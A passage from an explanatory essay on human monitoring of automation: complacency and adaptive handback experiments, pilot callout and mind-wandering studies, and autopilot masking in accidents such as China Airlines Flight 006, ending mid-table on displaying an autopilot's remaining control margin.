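Hart's drone operators could take work back from the automatic planner whenever they liked, and the busier operators' vehicles tracked targets less well. In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America instead had the computer give a task back to the operator for ten minutes and then take it over again. This is a form of adaptive allocation, in which a task moves between person and machine during operation, either on a schedule or according to the operator's state. Bainbridge had proposed a period of hands-on control in each shift to preserve skill. Parasuraman's group wanted to know whether such a period would also help people notice failures after the machine had resumed control.

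### Three tasks on one screen

The experiments used a simple NASA flight simulation that shows three tasks side by side on a screen. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe it in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. In the tracking task, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, the participant keeps two main tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, while the flow rates vary and a pump occasionally stops for a minute.

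In the third task, the participant monitors four engine gauges, whose pointers normally wander around the middle of the scale. When a pointer starts to wander around a different point, the engine has a malfunction, and the participant must press the key for that gauge.

In most of the experiments, software monitored the engines. When it detected a malfunction, it lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the malfunction to notice it and press the key. After that the gauge reset itself, so a miss had no further consequences. There were 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes, far more than a pilot would meet in a real cockpit.

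### Steady reliability and complacency

The 1992 report covers 24 adults who worked for two hours in ten-minute blocks, doing the tracking and fuel tasks by hand throughout. For some of them, the software caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

People whose software alternated in reliability were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed. People whose software had constant reliability caught far fewer, and it made no significant difference whether the software left them two malfunctions per block or seven. Having more malfunctions to catch therefore does not explain the gap, although the comparison between two and seven is weak because only 24 people were split across four schedules. The researchers suggested that people who use a machine that never changes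 judge it early and stop revising that judgement. When the software stopped detecting any malfunctions in the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the others.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported two experiments with 40 people in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). After about 20 minutes, people detected automation failures less well when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. When engine monitoring was their only task, however, they did it very well in both conditions. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), generalised this finding, concluding that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Complacency therefore differs from the boredom of the drone operators, who had almost nothing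 else to do.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy collection edited by Morrison (1993), reports the size of the effect. Non-pilots found more than 75 per cent of malfunctions when they monitored the engines by hand, but only about 32 per cent of those that the automation missed. For eight experienced pilots, the rate fell from about 70 to 55 per cent. At the lower level of reliability, the person and the software together did worse than the person alone. Software that catches 56 per cent of malfunctions and a person who catches 32 per cent of the rest together catch about 70 per cent.

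It is debatable how much of this should be called complacency. The experimenters had told participants to focus on the other two tasks because the engine task would be automated. They had also warned them to watch for the software's misses, but someone who took the first instruction seriously would look at the gauges less. Still, the group with alternating reliability received the same instructions and monitored the engines much better. It did so without doing measurably worse at tracking or fuel management, so the constant-reliability group evidently had attention to spare.

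These failures were also very frequent, at 12 or more an hour. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested more realistic conditions by having the automation fail only once in a session. People who had other tasks often missed the failure, particularly when it came late in the session.

### Ten minutes of manual monitoring

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested handing control back as a remedy in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants worked for three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second, one group took over engine monitoring from the software for ten minutes. A second group did so only if they had been detecting too few failures. For a control group, engine monitoring stayed automated throughout.

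Morrison's collection gives figures from an early account of this work, which tested 18 non-pilots. During the first 40 minutes, all three groups detected about 35 per cent of the automation's failures. In the ten minutes after the manual period, the two handback groups detected about 60 per cent and the control group about 30. Over the remaining 40 minutes, the handback groups averaged roughly 62 per cent, but their advantage over the control group shrank during that time. Experienced pilots showed a similar improvement from a higher starting point.

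The handback had the same effect whether it came on schedule or depended on the person's score. This may be because nearly everyone was doing badly by then, so a rule based on scores would have handed control back to most of them anyway.

Because the benefit faded, the researchers tried two handbacks, in the fifth and eighth ten-minute blocks of a two-hour experiment. Detection was better after the handbacks than before, and they concluded that repeated handbacks could sustain performance over long periods. Two handbacks in a single session are weak evidence for that. An operator who has had a handback every half hour for a year may treat it the way German train drivers treated their pedal.

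### Attempts to repeat the result

Later writers often treat the benefit as established. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, for example, lists the 1996 experiment among studies showing that adaptive automation improves performance, reduces workload or preserves skill.

The closest attempt to repeat it failed. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (2013), Stader, Leavens and colleagues gave 60 people either the original simulation or its successor, on a cathode-ray or flat screen. All 60 monitored the engines by hand for a period in the middle of the experiment, but they showed no significant benefit compared with a control group that had no manual period. Mustapha Mouloua co-wrote both this paper and the 1996 article.

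The larger study's non-significant result does not rule out a benefit, and the comparison depended on a single control group. But the early experiment found an improvement of nearly 30 percentage points with about six people per group, and an effect that large should have had a fair chance of showing up again in the larger study. The true effect is probably smaller than first reported, or it depends on features of the display. Monitoring performance differed significantly between the two versions of the simulation, which makes the display explanation more plausible.

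Other researchers have tried to choose better moments for the switch. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, recorded the brain waves of students working on the same kind of simulation. Every two seconds their software calculated an index of engagement,

E = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

where the three terms are the shares of electrical power in the fast beta waves and the slower alpha and theta waves. A higher value is supposed to mean a more engaged person. The software used the index to switch the tracking task between manual and automatic. Each student had a partner who received exactly the same switches at the same times, regardless of the partner's own brain waves.

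Performance did not differ significantly between the 20 or so students who controlled the switching through their brain waves and the partners who did not. Students with a more complacent attitude to automation, though, had better situation awareness when their own brain waves controlled the switching. The experiment provides little evidence on whether handbacks work, since both groups had them. Like the 1996 comparison, it suggests that elaborate timing adds little to detection.

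### Why a manual period might help

At least four explanations fit the original result, and they predict different things.

| Possible cause | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The operator knows the current state of the engines | The benefit fades as the state changes, and handing back a different task does not help |
| The operator has practised spotting malfunctions | The benefit lasts, and practice before the session works as well |
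| The operator has learned how often malfunctions occur | A manual period without malfunctions does nothing, while a report of the software's misses helps |
| The change has woken the operator up | Handing back any task, or a telephone call, works as well |

Of the four explanations, practice is the least likely to fully explain the benefit. The participants had already practised the task by hand and were good at it, and a skill would not normally fade within 40 minutes. The other three could all produce a temporary benefit. Counting false alarms would help distinguish them, because someone who merely expects more malfunctions should also report more that are not there, as the baggage screeners did when threats became common.

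*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (Farrell and Lewandowsky, 2000) reproduced the main findings in a computer simulation. A network of simple connected units showed complacency, an effect of whether reliability varied, and recovery after a period of regained control. The success of a fairly simple model makes an explanation based on learned habits credible, though a model can match people's behaviour for the wrong reasons.

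Ten minutes of manual monitoring contained 16 malfunctions in the simulation, but would almost certainly contain none in an airliner. If the benefit comes from handling the gauges and knowing their state, a real manual period might still provide it. If it comes from meeting malfunctions, the airline would have to add artificial ones, and the handback would become another way of planting signals. An experiment with a manual period in which nothing goes wrong would do much to settle where the benefit comes from, and would be far closer to what an operator could actually be given.

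### Does manual control help while it lasts?

The evidence is mixed on whether a handback helps operators notice problems during the manual period itself, when they can feel what the machine is doing. Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, put 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engined aeroplane. Each pilot faced a gradual engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot.

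Pilots took about 20 seconds to notice the engine failure, whether flying by hand or on autopilot. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 spotted it from an engine gauge, compared with seven when flying by hand, which suggests that the autopilot left them more time to look at the instruments. The ice did not show on any display. Pilots flying by hand noticed it after 70 seconds on average, compared with 78 on autopilot, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Eight pilots on autopilot realised that something was wrong only when the aeroplane began to stall, as did two flying by hand. Those two had apparently been correcting for the ice, as an autopilot would, without being aware of it.

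Whether pilots kept their hands on the control column made a larger difference than the mode of flight. In this simulator, the column moved with the autopilot's commands. In the icing scenario, the 13 pilots who held it while the autopilot flew detected the problem an average of 23 seconds sooner than the other seven. Only two of the 13 discovered the problem from the stall, compared with six of the seven. The pilots chose whether to hold the column, so the more careful ones may have been both more likely to hold it and quicker to notice the problem. But holding the column takes almost no effort, and the autopilot still does the flying.

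### When the machine does the job better

Performance drops during manual periods whenever the operator does the task less well than the machine. The published detection rates allow a rough estimate of this loss. Suppose an operator catches 35 per cent of the malfunctions the software misses without a handback, 62 per cent of them for 40 minutes after one, and 75 per cent of all malfunctions when monitoring by hand. The table compares 50 minutes of automation with ten minutes of manual monitoring followed by 40 of automation.

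| Malfunctions the software catches | Total caught, automated throughout | Total caught, with a manual period |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 72% | 82% |
| 87.5% | 92% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% |

Handing control back is clearly worthwhile when the software is poor. At 87.5 per cent reliability, the higher of the two levels in the 1992 experiment, the malfunctions missed during the manual period already cancel out the gain. When the software is very reliable, which is when operators become inattentive, nearly all of the effect is a loss.

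The loss disappears if the software keeps monitoring during the manual period and corrects whatever the operator misses. A second pilot or an automatic protection can do the same when someone flies by hand. But the better these backups are, the less the process depends on the operator's work, and the closer the manual period comes to a contrived task. Operators may not mind. Bailey and colleagues cite research in which operators strongly preferred to keep manual control even of tasks they could have automated.

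Switching can itself cause trouble, though in one early experiment, 24 people who alternated between ten-minute manual and automated periods did no worse on returning to manual control than before. Another experiment in Morrison's collection let participants automate the tracking task for two minutes at a time. They switched between three and ten times in 20 minutes, and those who switched more performed worse. The results were preliminary, and people who were struggling may have turned on the automation more often. Switching did less harm when the participants chose the moment than when the computer did, but choosing also takes effort. In Bailey's second experiment, students who had to press a button to get ten seconds of automation reported a higher workload and managed their fuel less well than partners who received the same switches without asking.

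In a real cockpit, a handover between pilot and automation can leave nobody in control. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes how the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 approached San Francisco in July 2013 believing that the autothrottle was controlling their speed, when it was in a "hold" mode that did not. The aeroplane slowed too much and struck a seawall, and three passengers died. A planned handback therefore needs an unmistakable sign of who has the task. Parasuraman's participants received a warning before the software resumed monitoring the engines.

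Manual control can also expose a fault elsewhere. In the 2009 Washington Metrorail collision, an operator was driving a train by hand during rush hour, against the rules. The train was going much slower than its authorised speed, so it stopped entirely within a section of track where a faulty circuit could not detect it. The control system kept sending speed commands to the next train, which ran into the back of it, killing nine people. The circuit would also have failed to detect an automatically driven train, but that train would have been moving faster when the circuit stopped detecting it.

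### Sharing a task instead of alternating

A designer can also keep the operator permanently involved by automating only part of the task. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested this with a navigation task in which people chose routes with help from a computer adviser. The computer's role varied from none, through recommending an option or acting with the person's consent, to deciding everything. When the computer failed, people who had been leaving decisions to it had poorer situation awareness and took longer to decide for themselves. Giving people more control reduced the problem. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out decisions to passively receiving them.

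A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people coped worse when the automation failed, and their situation awareness declined. These harms were most likely to appear when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

A designer can have the machine filter readings, plot trends and estimate what will happen, and leave the operator to decide what to do. Deciding is meaningful work, but leaving it to the operator gives up some of the routine performance that the owners bought the machine for, and it is impossible where decisions are needed faster than a person can make them. In such systems, occasional manual control may be the only meaningful work that is practical to give the operator.

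### Manual flying and skill

Airlines have reasons for manual flying besides the benefit that faded in Parasuraman's experiments. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, after its airspeed sensors failed and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had to fly by hand at high altitude in turbulence. They made excessive control movements and, according to the accident investigators, probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings.

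In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines that continuous use of automatic flight systems could erode pilots' ability to recover an aeroplane quickly from an undesired state. The alert, which the NRC quotes, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload was low and outside the airspace where aeroplanes cruise with reduced vertical separation. This limits the risk of practice but excludes the conditions that the crew of Flight 447 faced, so pilots have to practise high-altitude handling in a simulator. The alert also noted that pilots on flights with extra crew may get few chances to fly manually, because more people share the same take-offs and landings.

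*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann. Recent flight practice predicted the quality of a manual precision approach better than total flight experience or time since flight school. Pilots were not randomly assigned to more or less practice, so the result may partly reflect better pilots choosing to fly by hand more often.

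Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that pilots who relied on automation retained their hand-flying skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the aeroplane is. If so, a pilot who steers for ten minutes while the computer still shows where to point the nose is practising the skill least at risk. A more useful exercise would have the pilot navigate and diagnose faults without the computer's help.

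Rules for recent practice tend to rely on things that are easy to count. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. They also take an operating test every year. Gan and Gan report that in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found the FAA poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

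Organisations may choose to practise less as their machines improve. In a numerical example by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a highly informative automatic checker detects 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8 per cent for one with a less informative checker. But the first organisation finds that routine practice is no longer worth the cost. When the checkers fail, its staff detect 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent at the other organisation. These figures come from a model with assumed costs and would change if the assumptions did.

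Retraining after a failure comes too late to help with that failure. Gan and Gan calculate that an organisation must start with 37 per cent more skill than it needs if it loses 10 per cent of its skill in each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. An airline could estimate how fast its own pilots lose skill by testing them without automation at different intervals after their last manual practice, then use the results to decide how often they practise.

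## Real duties that compete with monitoring in the airline cockpit

Besides flying by hand, airline pilots talk to air traffic controllers, program the flight computer, run checklists and plan routes around bad weather. Having useful work does not ensure that they monitor well, because the work can draw their attention away from what they have to watch. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 noticed that a light meant to confirm that the landing gear was down had not come on. While they worked on the problem, which turned out to be a burned-out bulb, the aeroplane slowly descended without their noticing and crashed in the Florida Everglades.

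Airlines responded by dividing the work more clearly. The pilot flying has the main responsibility for the controls. The pilot monitoring watches for problems and makes callouts, which are set phrases said as the aeroplane nears an assigned altitude. The pilot monitoring also has other duties, such as answering the radio. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, examined how well pilots keep watch while handling these other duties.

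### Sixteen pilots and 142 callouts

The researchers tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator certified for airline training. Each acted as monitoring pilot on two arrivals and one approach, which lasted 16.5 minutes on average. The co-pilot, who worked for the experimenters, did whatever the participant asked but volunteered no help.

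About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the participant whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else. Each time, and also whenever a callout was due, the experimenter noted whether the participant was talking or operating equipment.

Each pilot had nine callouts to make. The experimenters lost two observations, and the pilots missed 35 of the remaining 142, or 25 per cent. Only one pilot made all nine. They did no worse on the last callout of a segment than on the first. Sixteen minutes is a short watch, but long enough for much of the usual vigilance decrement to appear. The pilots seldom watched for more than a few minutes without interruption, which may have protected them from a gradual decline.

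### What the other duties did

The interruptions had a price.

| What the monitoring pilot was doing | Probes with off-task thought | Callouts made |
|---|---|---|
| Only monitoring | 43% | 82% |
| Also talking or operating equipment | 10% | 42% |

Pilots who were busy with other duties rarely daydreamed, but they missed more than half of their callouts. The duties apparently kept them thinking about the flight but not watching the altimeter, since a task like answering a controller doesn't require looking at it.

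Even a pilot who looks at the altimeter while talking may miss what it shows, through inattentional blindness. Casner and Schooler also cite experiments in which a momentary diversion made people forget what they had meant to do. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a task critical to the flight and did not catch the omission with the checklist. Forgetting is also fairly common. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes found that 75 of 1,299 randomly sampled incident reports described pilots' memory failures.

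The simulator results are associations, because nobody assigned the interruptions at random. A controller may be more likely to call when the flight is already difficult. The 42 per cent figure also comes from only 26 callouts, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 25 and 60 per cent. But even the top of that range is well below 82 per cent, and the difference was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for repeated observations of the same pilots.

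### When pilots' minds wandered

The evidence that daydreaming caused misses is weaker. On the arrivals, where one assigned altitude followed another with few breaks, pilots made 91 per cent of callouts when they reported at the next probe that they were thinking about the flight, and 68 per cent when they reported thinking about something else. On the approach, where they often had to wait for the controller's next instruction, they made 70 per cent when they reported thinking about the flight and 92 per cent when they reported thinking about something else.

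The pilots timed their daydreaming a little, at most, although Casner and Schooler suggest that they saved it for convenient moments. Their evidence is that 84 per cent of off-task thoughts during the approach came in breaks between callouts. But 74 per cent of all the probes on the approach came in those breaks too, so pilots whose thoughts wandered at random would have produced nearly the same result. On the arrivals, the figures were 39 and 31 per cent. A simpler explanation for the reversal may be that a pilot who has just made a callout on the approach has nothing to call out for a while and starts thinking about something else.

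The researchers linked 23 of the 35 misses to other duties, off-task thought or both, and could not explain the remaining 12. Pilots had other duties at 15 of the misses (43 per cent), but at only 19 per cent of all callouts. They reported off-task thought near 14 of the misses (40 per cent), but also at 36 per cent of all probes, so some of those 14 misses probably coincided with off-task thought by chance. The probes were also too far apart to catch a brief lapse at the moment a callout was due, so off-task thought may have caused some of the unexplained misses.

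In an experiment published in 2014, the same researchers had studied what pilots think about while automation flies. Eighteen 747-400 pilots flew a simulated arrival into New York and chose how much of the descent to leave to the flight computer. When the computer managed the descent, the pilots were thinking about the immediate task at 27 per cent of probes, compared with 50 per cent when they managed more of it themselves. They were thinking about the wider flight (planning ahead, for example) at 56 per cent of probes, compared with 29 per cent. So automation seemed to give pilots time to think ahead, as its designers had hoped.

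Off-task thought was about equally common at both levels of automation, at 18 and 21 per cent of probes. It depended more on how well the flight was going. Pilots reported it at 21 per cent of probes when on course to meet the required altitudes and speeds, but at only 7 per cent when about to miss them. While operating the automation's controls, they reported it once in 43 probes. The comparison between levels of automation is rough, since pilots chose the level and only 24 probes came at the lower one. But if people's minds wander when the flight is going well, more reliable automation will give them more opportunities to do so.

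### The effect of being the monitor

In the 2015 experiment, the pilots also took a turn as pilot flying. When the automation was doing as much as it could, both roles consisted largely of watching it. Yet pilots reported off-task thought at 21 per cent of probes when they were assigned to fly and 41 per cent when they were assigned to monitor. Casner and Schooler suggest that the monitoring role makes a pilot feel less involved in the flight.

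The flying pilots were slightly busier, spending 30 per cent of the time on other activities compared with 22 per cent. At the rates of daydreaming in the table above, that difference would account for only about three percentage points of the gap.

However, the true gap may be smaller than 20 points because the paper's counts conflict. The 41 per cent figure comes from 41 off-task reports in 101 probes, but elsewhere the paper gives 34 in 102 for monitoring pilots under the same high automation. These counts add up to the totals for the two arrivals, so one of them probably belongs to the arrival that the other pilot flew by hand. If the correct count is 34 in 102, the monitoring figure is 33 per cent, and the difference between the roles might not be statistically significant. The pilots also flew eight other segments that tested their manual skills, which may have led them to take the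 flying role more seriously.

Regulators have tried to make the monitoring role sound more active. Airlines used to call the monitoring pilot the "pilot not flying". According to the ACT ARC, a committee that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on airline training, the FAA preferred "pilot monitoring" because it made more sense to describe pilots by what they do. The pilots Casner and Schooler studied had the newer title but still missed a quarter of their callouts.

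### The same lapses on real flights

Pilots in a simulator may be more careful than usual because they know researchers are watching. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports what Berman, an airline pilot, saw from the spare cockpit seat on 60 ordinary flights. He recorded 391 deviations from monitoring procedures, about 6.5 per flight. The most common was a missing or late "1,000 feet to go" callout, which Dismukes and Berman estimate happened about a third of the time.

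Real duties often competed with monitoring. One crew missed a message about the fuel system while planning how to avoid bad weather. A captain began checking the cockpit panels early and did not watch the autopilot level the aeroplane off. Only one observer recorded these cases, so nobody could check his notes against another person's. He also could not always tell whether a pilot had looked at an instrument.

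On the 31 flights for which the researchers traced consequences, 89 per cent of all departures from procedure had no visible effect. The autopilot usually levelled off correctly whether or not anyone made the callout, and a chime sounded at the same point. So on most flights the callout is much like a contrived task, doing little more than showing that somebody is watching the altitude. It matters when someone has set the automation wrongly, because then the chime may not sound and the aeroplane may not level off.

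### Moving duties away from critical moments

The most direct remedy is for pilots to do other work when there is less to watch. The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) advises airlines to identify the parts of a flight where the aeroplane is most likely to leave its intended path, and advises pilots to do other tasks outside those periods. For example, pilots can brief the approach beforehand.

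Casner and Schooler's pilots were busy with other duties at 19 per cent of callouts and 22 per cent of probes, so they evidently made little attempt to keep those duties from overlapping with callouts. Some clashes come from an airline's own rules. Dismukes and Berman describe a procedure that required the monitoring pilot to make every entry in the flight computer, even during descent and approach, when that pilot was already busy.

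The benefit would be limited, though. If the simulator pilots had always been free of other duties and had made 82 per cent of their callouts, they would have missed about 25 callouts instead of 35. Pilots also cannot postpone a controller's call, and a first officer who delays loading take-off data to watch a complicated taxi may hold up the departure.

None of these sources reports a trial of rescheduling, but one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign a simulated controller's calls to come either just as a callout is due or a minute earlier. If the effect is as large as the one Casner and Schooler observed, about 20 callouts under each condition would usually be enough to detect it, though the trial might need somewhat more because callouts by the same pilot tend to be alike. The trial would also show whether the interruptions cause the misses.

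### Reminders

Dismukes and Berman describe pilots who turn on the taxi light after being cleared to land, as a reminder that they have clearance. This works only if they look at the switch before landing, and only one of the pilots Berman observed habitually checked it at a fixed point in the approach.

An automatic reminder does not depend on such a habit, but people can come to rely on it. The altitude chime is meant to back up the callout, yet pilots often made the callout only after hearing the chime. Dismukes and Berman suggest that airlines might accept this and focus instead on making sure crews set the right altitude. Casner and Schooler cite Palmer and Degani's work on electronic checklists, which found that adding more automation to help pilots monitor could make them less engaged in monitoring.

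### Active monitoring procedures

Another approach is to define monitoring as a series of actions. Robert Sumwalt, a longtime advocate of better cockpit monitoring, proposed that pilots actively monitor a wider set of flight parameters. Dismukes and Berman suggest that the monitoring pilot state the size of an error, such as "twenty knots fast". They also recommend that one pilot point to a newly entered altitude and the other confirm it aloud, as some airlines do.

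The evidence for these procedures is mostly indirect. The Flight Safety Foundation based its 20 recommendations on existing airline practice and expert judgement. It cites audits in which crews rated poor or marginal at monitoring mismanaged three times as many errors as crews rated good or outstanding, but the crews that monitored well may have been better in general. Casner and Schooler also point out that pilots daydreamed and missed callouts even though they already had a formal duty to monitor altitude. Requiring more callouts could therefore lead to more missed callouts. *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, a set of NASA slides apparently from about 2014, describes the problem as getting plenty of attention at the time but having "no solutions".

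The FAA nevertheless required US airlines to provide training in pilot monitoring by March 2019. Such training has to cover speaking up about problems as well as noticing them. On the flights Berman observed, monitoring captains caught 28 per cent of the flying first officer's departures from procedure, while monitoring first officers caught only 12 per cent of the captain's. He could not tell whether the first officers had noticed fewer departures or had kept quiet about more of them.

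Pilots also get little feedback on their monitoring. Poor handling can end in a bounced landing, but when a pilot forgets to check an altitude, the aeroplane usually levels off as normal. To provide feedback in training, Dismukes and Berman suggest that an instructor privately ask one pilot to make a deliberate mistake for the other to catch. Like the screeners' fictitious weapons, the mistake is a planted signal that the instructor can reveal afterwards. They did not test the idea, but an airline that already sends observers on ordinary flights could test it by training some crews this way and comparing how many real errors they and other crews catch.

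## Feedback and crew conversation when an autopilot works silently

Pilots can watch their instruments carefully and still miss a fault, because an autopilot that corrects for a fault also hides it. Pilots and engineers call this masking, and Bainbridge warned of it in automatic control generally. If an engine slowly loses power, for example, the autopilot turns the controls just enough to keep the wings level, until it can turn them no further.

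In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Norman (1989) used two cases of masking to argue that accidents should be blamed on a lack of feedback and interaction between the machine and its operators, rather than on too much automation.

### A failed engine and a leaking tank

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. In Norman's account, the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the crew then had too little time to find the cause. The aeroplane rolled over and fell 31,500 feet.

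The accident investigators disagreed about how much time the crew had and what they knew. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the flight engineer saw that the engine was not responding to its throttle, told the captain and tried to restart it. The crew had "more than enough time" to prevent the loss of control, but they missed how much the autopilot was correcting to keep the aeroplane level.

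A pilot would normally use the rudder to counter the uneven thrust, but this autopilot could only use the wing surfaces that roll the aeroplane, so it turned the control wheel further and further to the left. The times in the table are counted from the moment the engine failed to speed up with the others.

| Time | Control wheel | Share of the autopilot's limit | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min 20 s | 7° left | 31% | 2° left |
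| 2 min 0 s | 20° left | 87% | 3° left |
| 2 min 33 s | 22.9° left | 100% | 3° left |
| 2 min 48 s | 22.9° left | 100% | Level |
| 3 min 23 s | About 22.9° left | 100% | 23° right |

Seventeen seconds later, the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. By then the aeroplane was banked 64° to the right. It rolled all the way over, and he stabilised it only at about 9,500 feet, after it had left the clouds and he could see the horizon. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

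Masking explains only the first two and a half minutes, when the bank hardly changed while the autopilot used up its remaining control. In the last 50 seconds, the captain's instruments showed a growing bank to the right, but he was concentrating on the falling airspeed and did not notice it on the instrument right beside the airspeed indicator. The NTSB blamed his preoccupation with the engine problem and his reliance on the autopilot.

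Norman's second case comes from a report that an airline captain submitted to a NASA safety programme in 1987. Shortly after the aeroplane levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer, who managed its systems, noticed that the level in tank 3 was falling even though he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing. While he was away, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and had the first officer disconnect the autopilot. The aeroplane began to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance. The second officer came back and reported that fuel was streaming from the wing.

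The autopilot had been correcting for the lost weight. Any of the three crew members could have seen the wheel turning, but none did until the fuel gauge prompted them to look.

### What a human first officer would have said

Norman asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands control to an autopilot on one flight and to a first officer, who flies by hand, on another. As the first officer made larger and larger corrections, he would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Norman thought the crew would then almost certainly have found either fault much earlier.

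The Dutch icing experiment by Van Den Eijkel and colleagues comes close to testing this, because the researchers asked the pilots to speak aloud as if they had a co-pilot. More pilots spoke up before the stall when flying by hand than on autopilot. When flying by hand, they noticed that they had to keep trimming the nose down, which is almost exactly the remark Norman imagined. But on average they mentioned it only about 20 seconds before the aeroplane would have stalled, and two did not mention it in time. A human pilot is therefore more likely than a silent autopilot to reveal a growing correction, but may not do so reliably or in time.

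Earlier experiments cited by Van Den Eijkel and colleagues also had mixed results. People who controlled a simple tracking task by hand noticed a change in its behaviour sooner than people who only watched. But in a large-jet simulator, pilots who were watching noticed departures from the flight path sooner than pilots who were flying, perhaps because those flying were too busy.

Crew conversation can fail too. Norman describes a commuter aeroplane that crashed on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, in 1979 with no automation involved. The first officer remarked that the approach was too low, and the captain did not answer. The captain was incapacitated, possibly already dead from a heart attack, but his silence was not unusual because he hardly ever answered. He was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. In an earlier simulator study at United Airlines, captains pretended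 to become incapacitated during an approach. The other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise this and correct the situation, and a quarter of the aeroplanes hit the simulated ground.

Norman uses the Cape Cod crash to show that people can lose track of what is happening even without automation. The crash also weakens his comparison, which depends on a first officer who talks freely to a captain who listens. On Flight 006, the first officer told the captain that the speed was falling and later that the aeroplane was banking right. The second warning came only around the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, and nobody mentioned the wheel.

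### A turned wheel is easy to miss

Norman acknowledges that in all three cases the crew had the information they needed. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a full-motion NASA simulator of a Boeing 727. The second officer again missed the turned wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident. Ordinary cockpit work distracted him, and the participants decided afterwards that the wheel was not very noticeable.

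This was one crew in an unplanned test, but the engine failure in the Dutch experiment suggests the same thing. As the engine lost power, the autopilot turned the wheel by up to 30° over a minute. More than half of the pilots had their hands on the wheel, yet none named its movement as the first sign of trouble. They usually noticed something else first, when the wheel had turned only about 10°, assuming it moved steadily, so some might have noticed its movement later.

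The moving control column was much more useful with the ice, which no display revealed. Every pilot who detected the ice in time on autopilot did so through the column. In *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, the thesis behind the 2025 paper, van den Eijkel (2023) reports that one pilot said "Everything was hyper-stable" apart from a strange forward movement. An autopilot can therefore make an odd movement stand out by keeping everything else still.

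Some newer aeroplanes lack even this cue because their controls do not move with the autopilot's commands. Pilots cannot feel what the autopilot is doing by resting their hands on these controls, so the designer has to show it another way.

A crew can also notice the wheel and misread it. In January 2021, as Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 climbed away from Jakarta, the left engine's thrust dropped while the right engine stayed at climb power. The autopilot turned the wheel to the right but could not hold the right turn, and the aeroplane slowly rolled left. In van den Eijkel's account, an automatic "bank angle" alert then surprised the crew. They saw the wheel turned fully to the right and thought the aeroplane was banking too far to the right, so the pilot flying turned the wheel hard left. The aeroplane dived, and everyone on board died.

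### Showing effort and remaining margin

Better feedback would show pilots what the autopilot is doing and how much longer it can keep doing it. An autopilot compares the bank it wants with the bank it measures and turns the wheel to remove the difference. As long as it succeeds, the difference stays close to zero, and the size of the fault appears only in the correction. If u is the present correction and U is the largest the autopilot can make, the remaining margin is

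m = U − |u|

If the correction is growing at a rate r, the time left before the autopilot reaches its limit is roughly

t = m / r

Two minutes after the engine on Flight 006 stopped responding, the autopilot had turned the wheel 20° out of a possible 22.9°, leaving 2.9°. The wheel had turned about 13° in the previous 30 seconds, or 0.43° per second, so the formula gives about seven seconds until the autopilot reached its limit. It took 33 seconds because the correction began to grow more slowly, so a display should present such a forecast as a rough estimate. Knowing that the autopilot had used 87 per cent of its control would still have been valuable, since the captain did not disconnect it for another minute and 40 seconds.

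The next table shows what different kinds of feedback could have told the crew at the two-minute point.

| Kind of feedback | What the crew would have learned |
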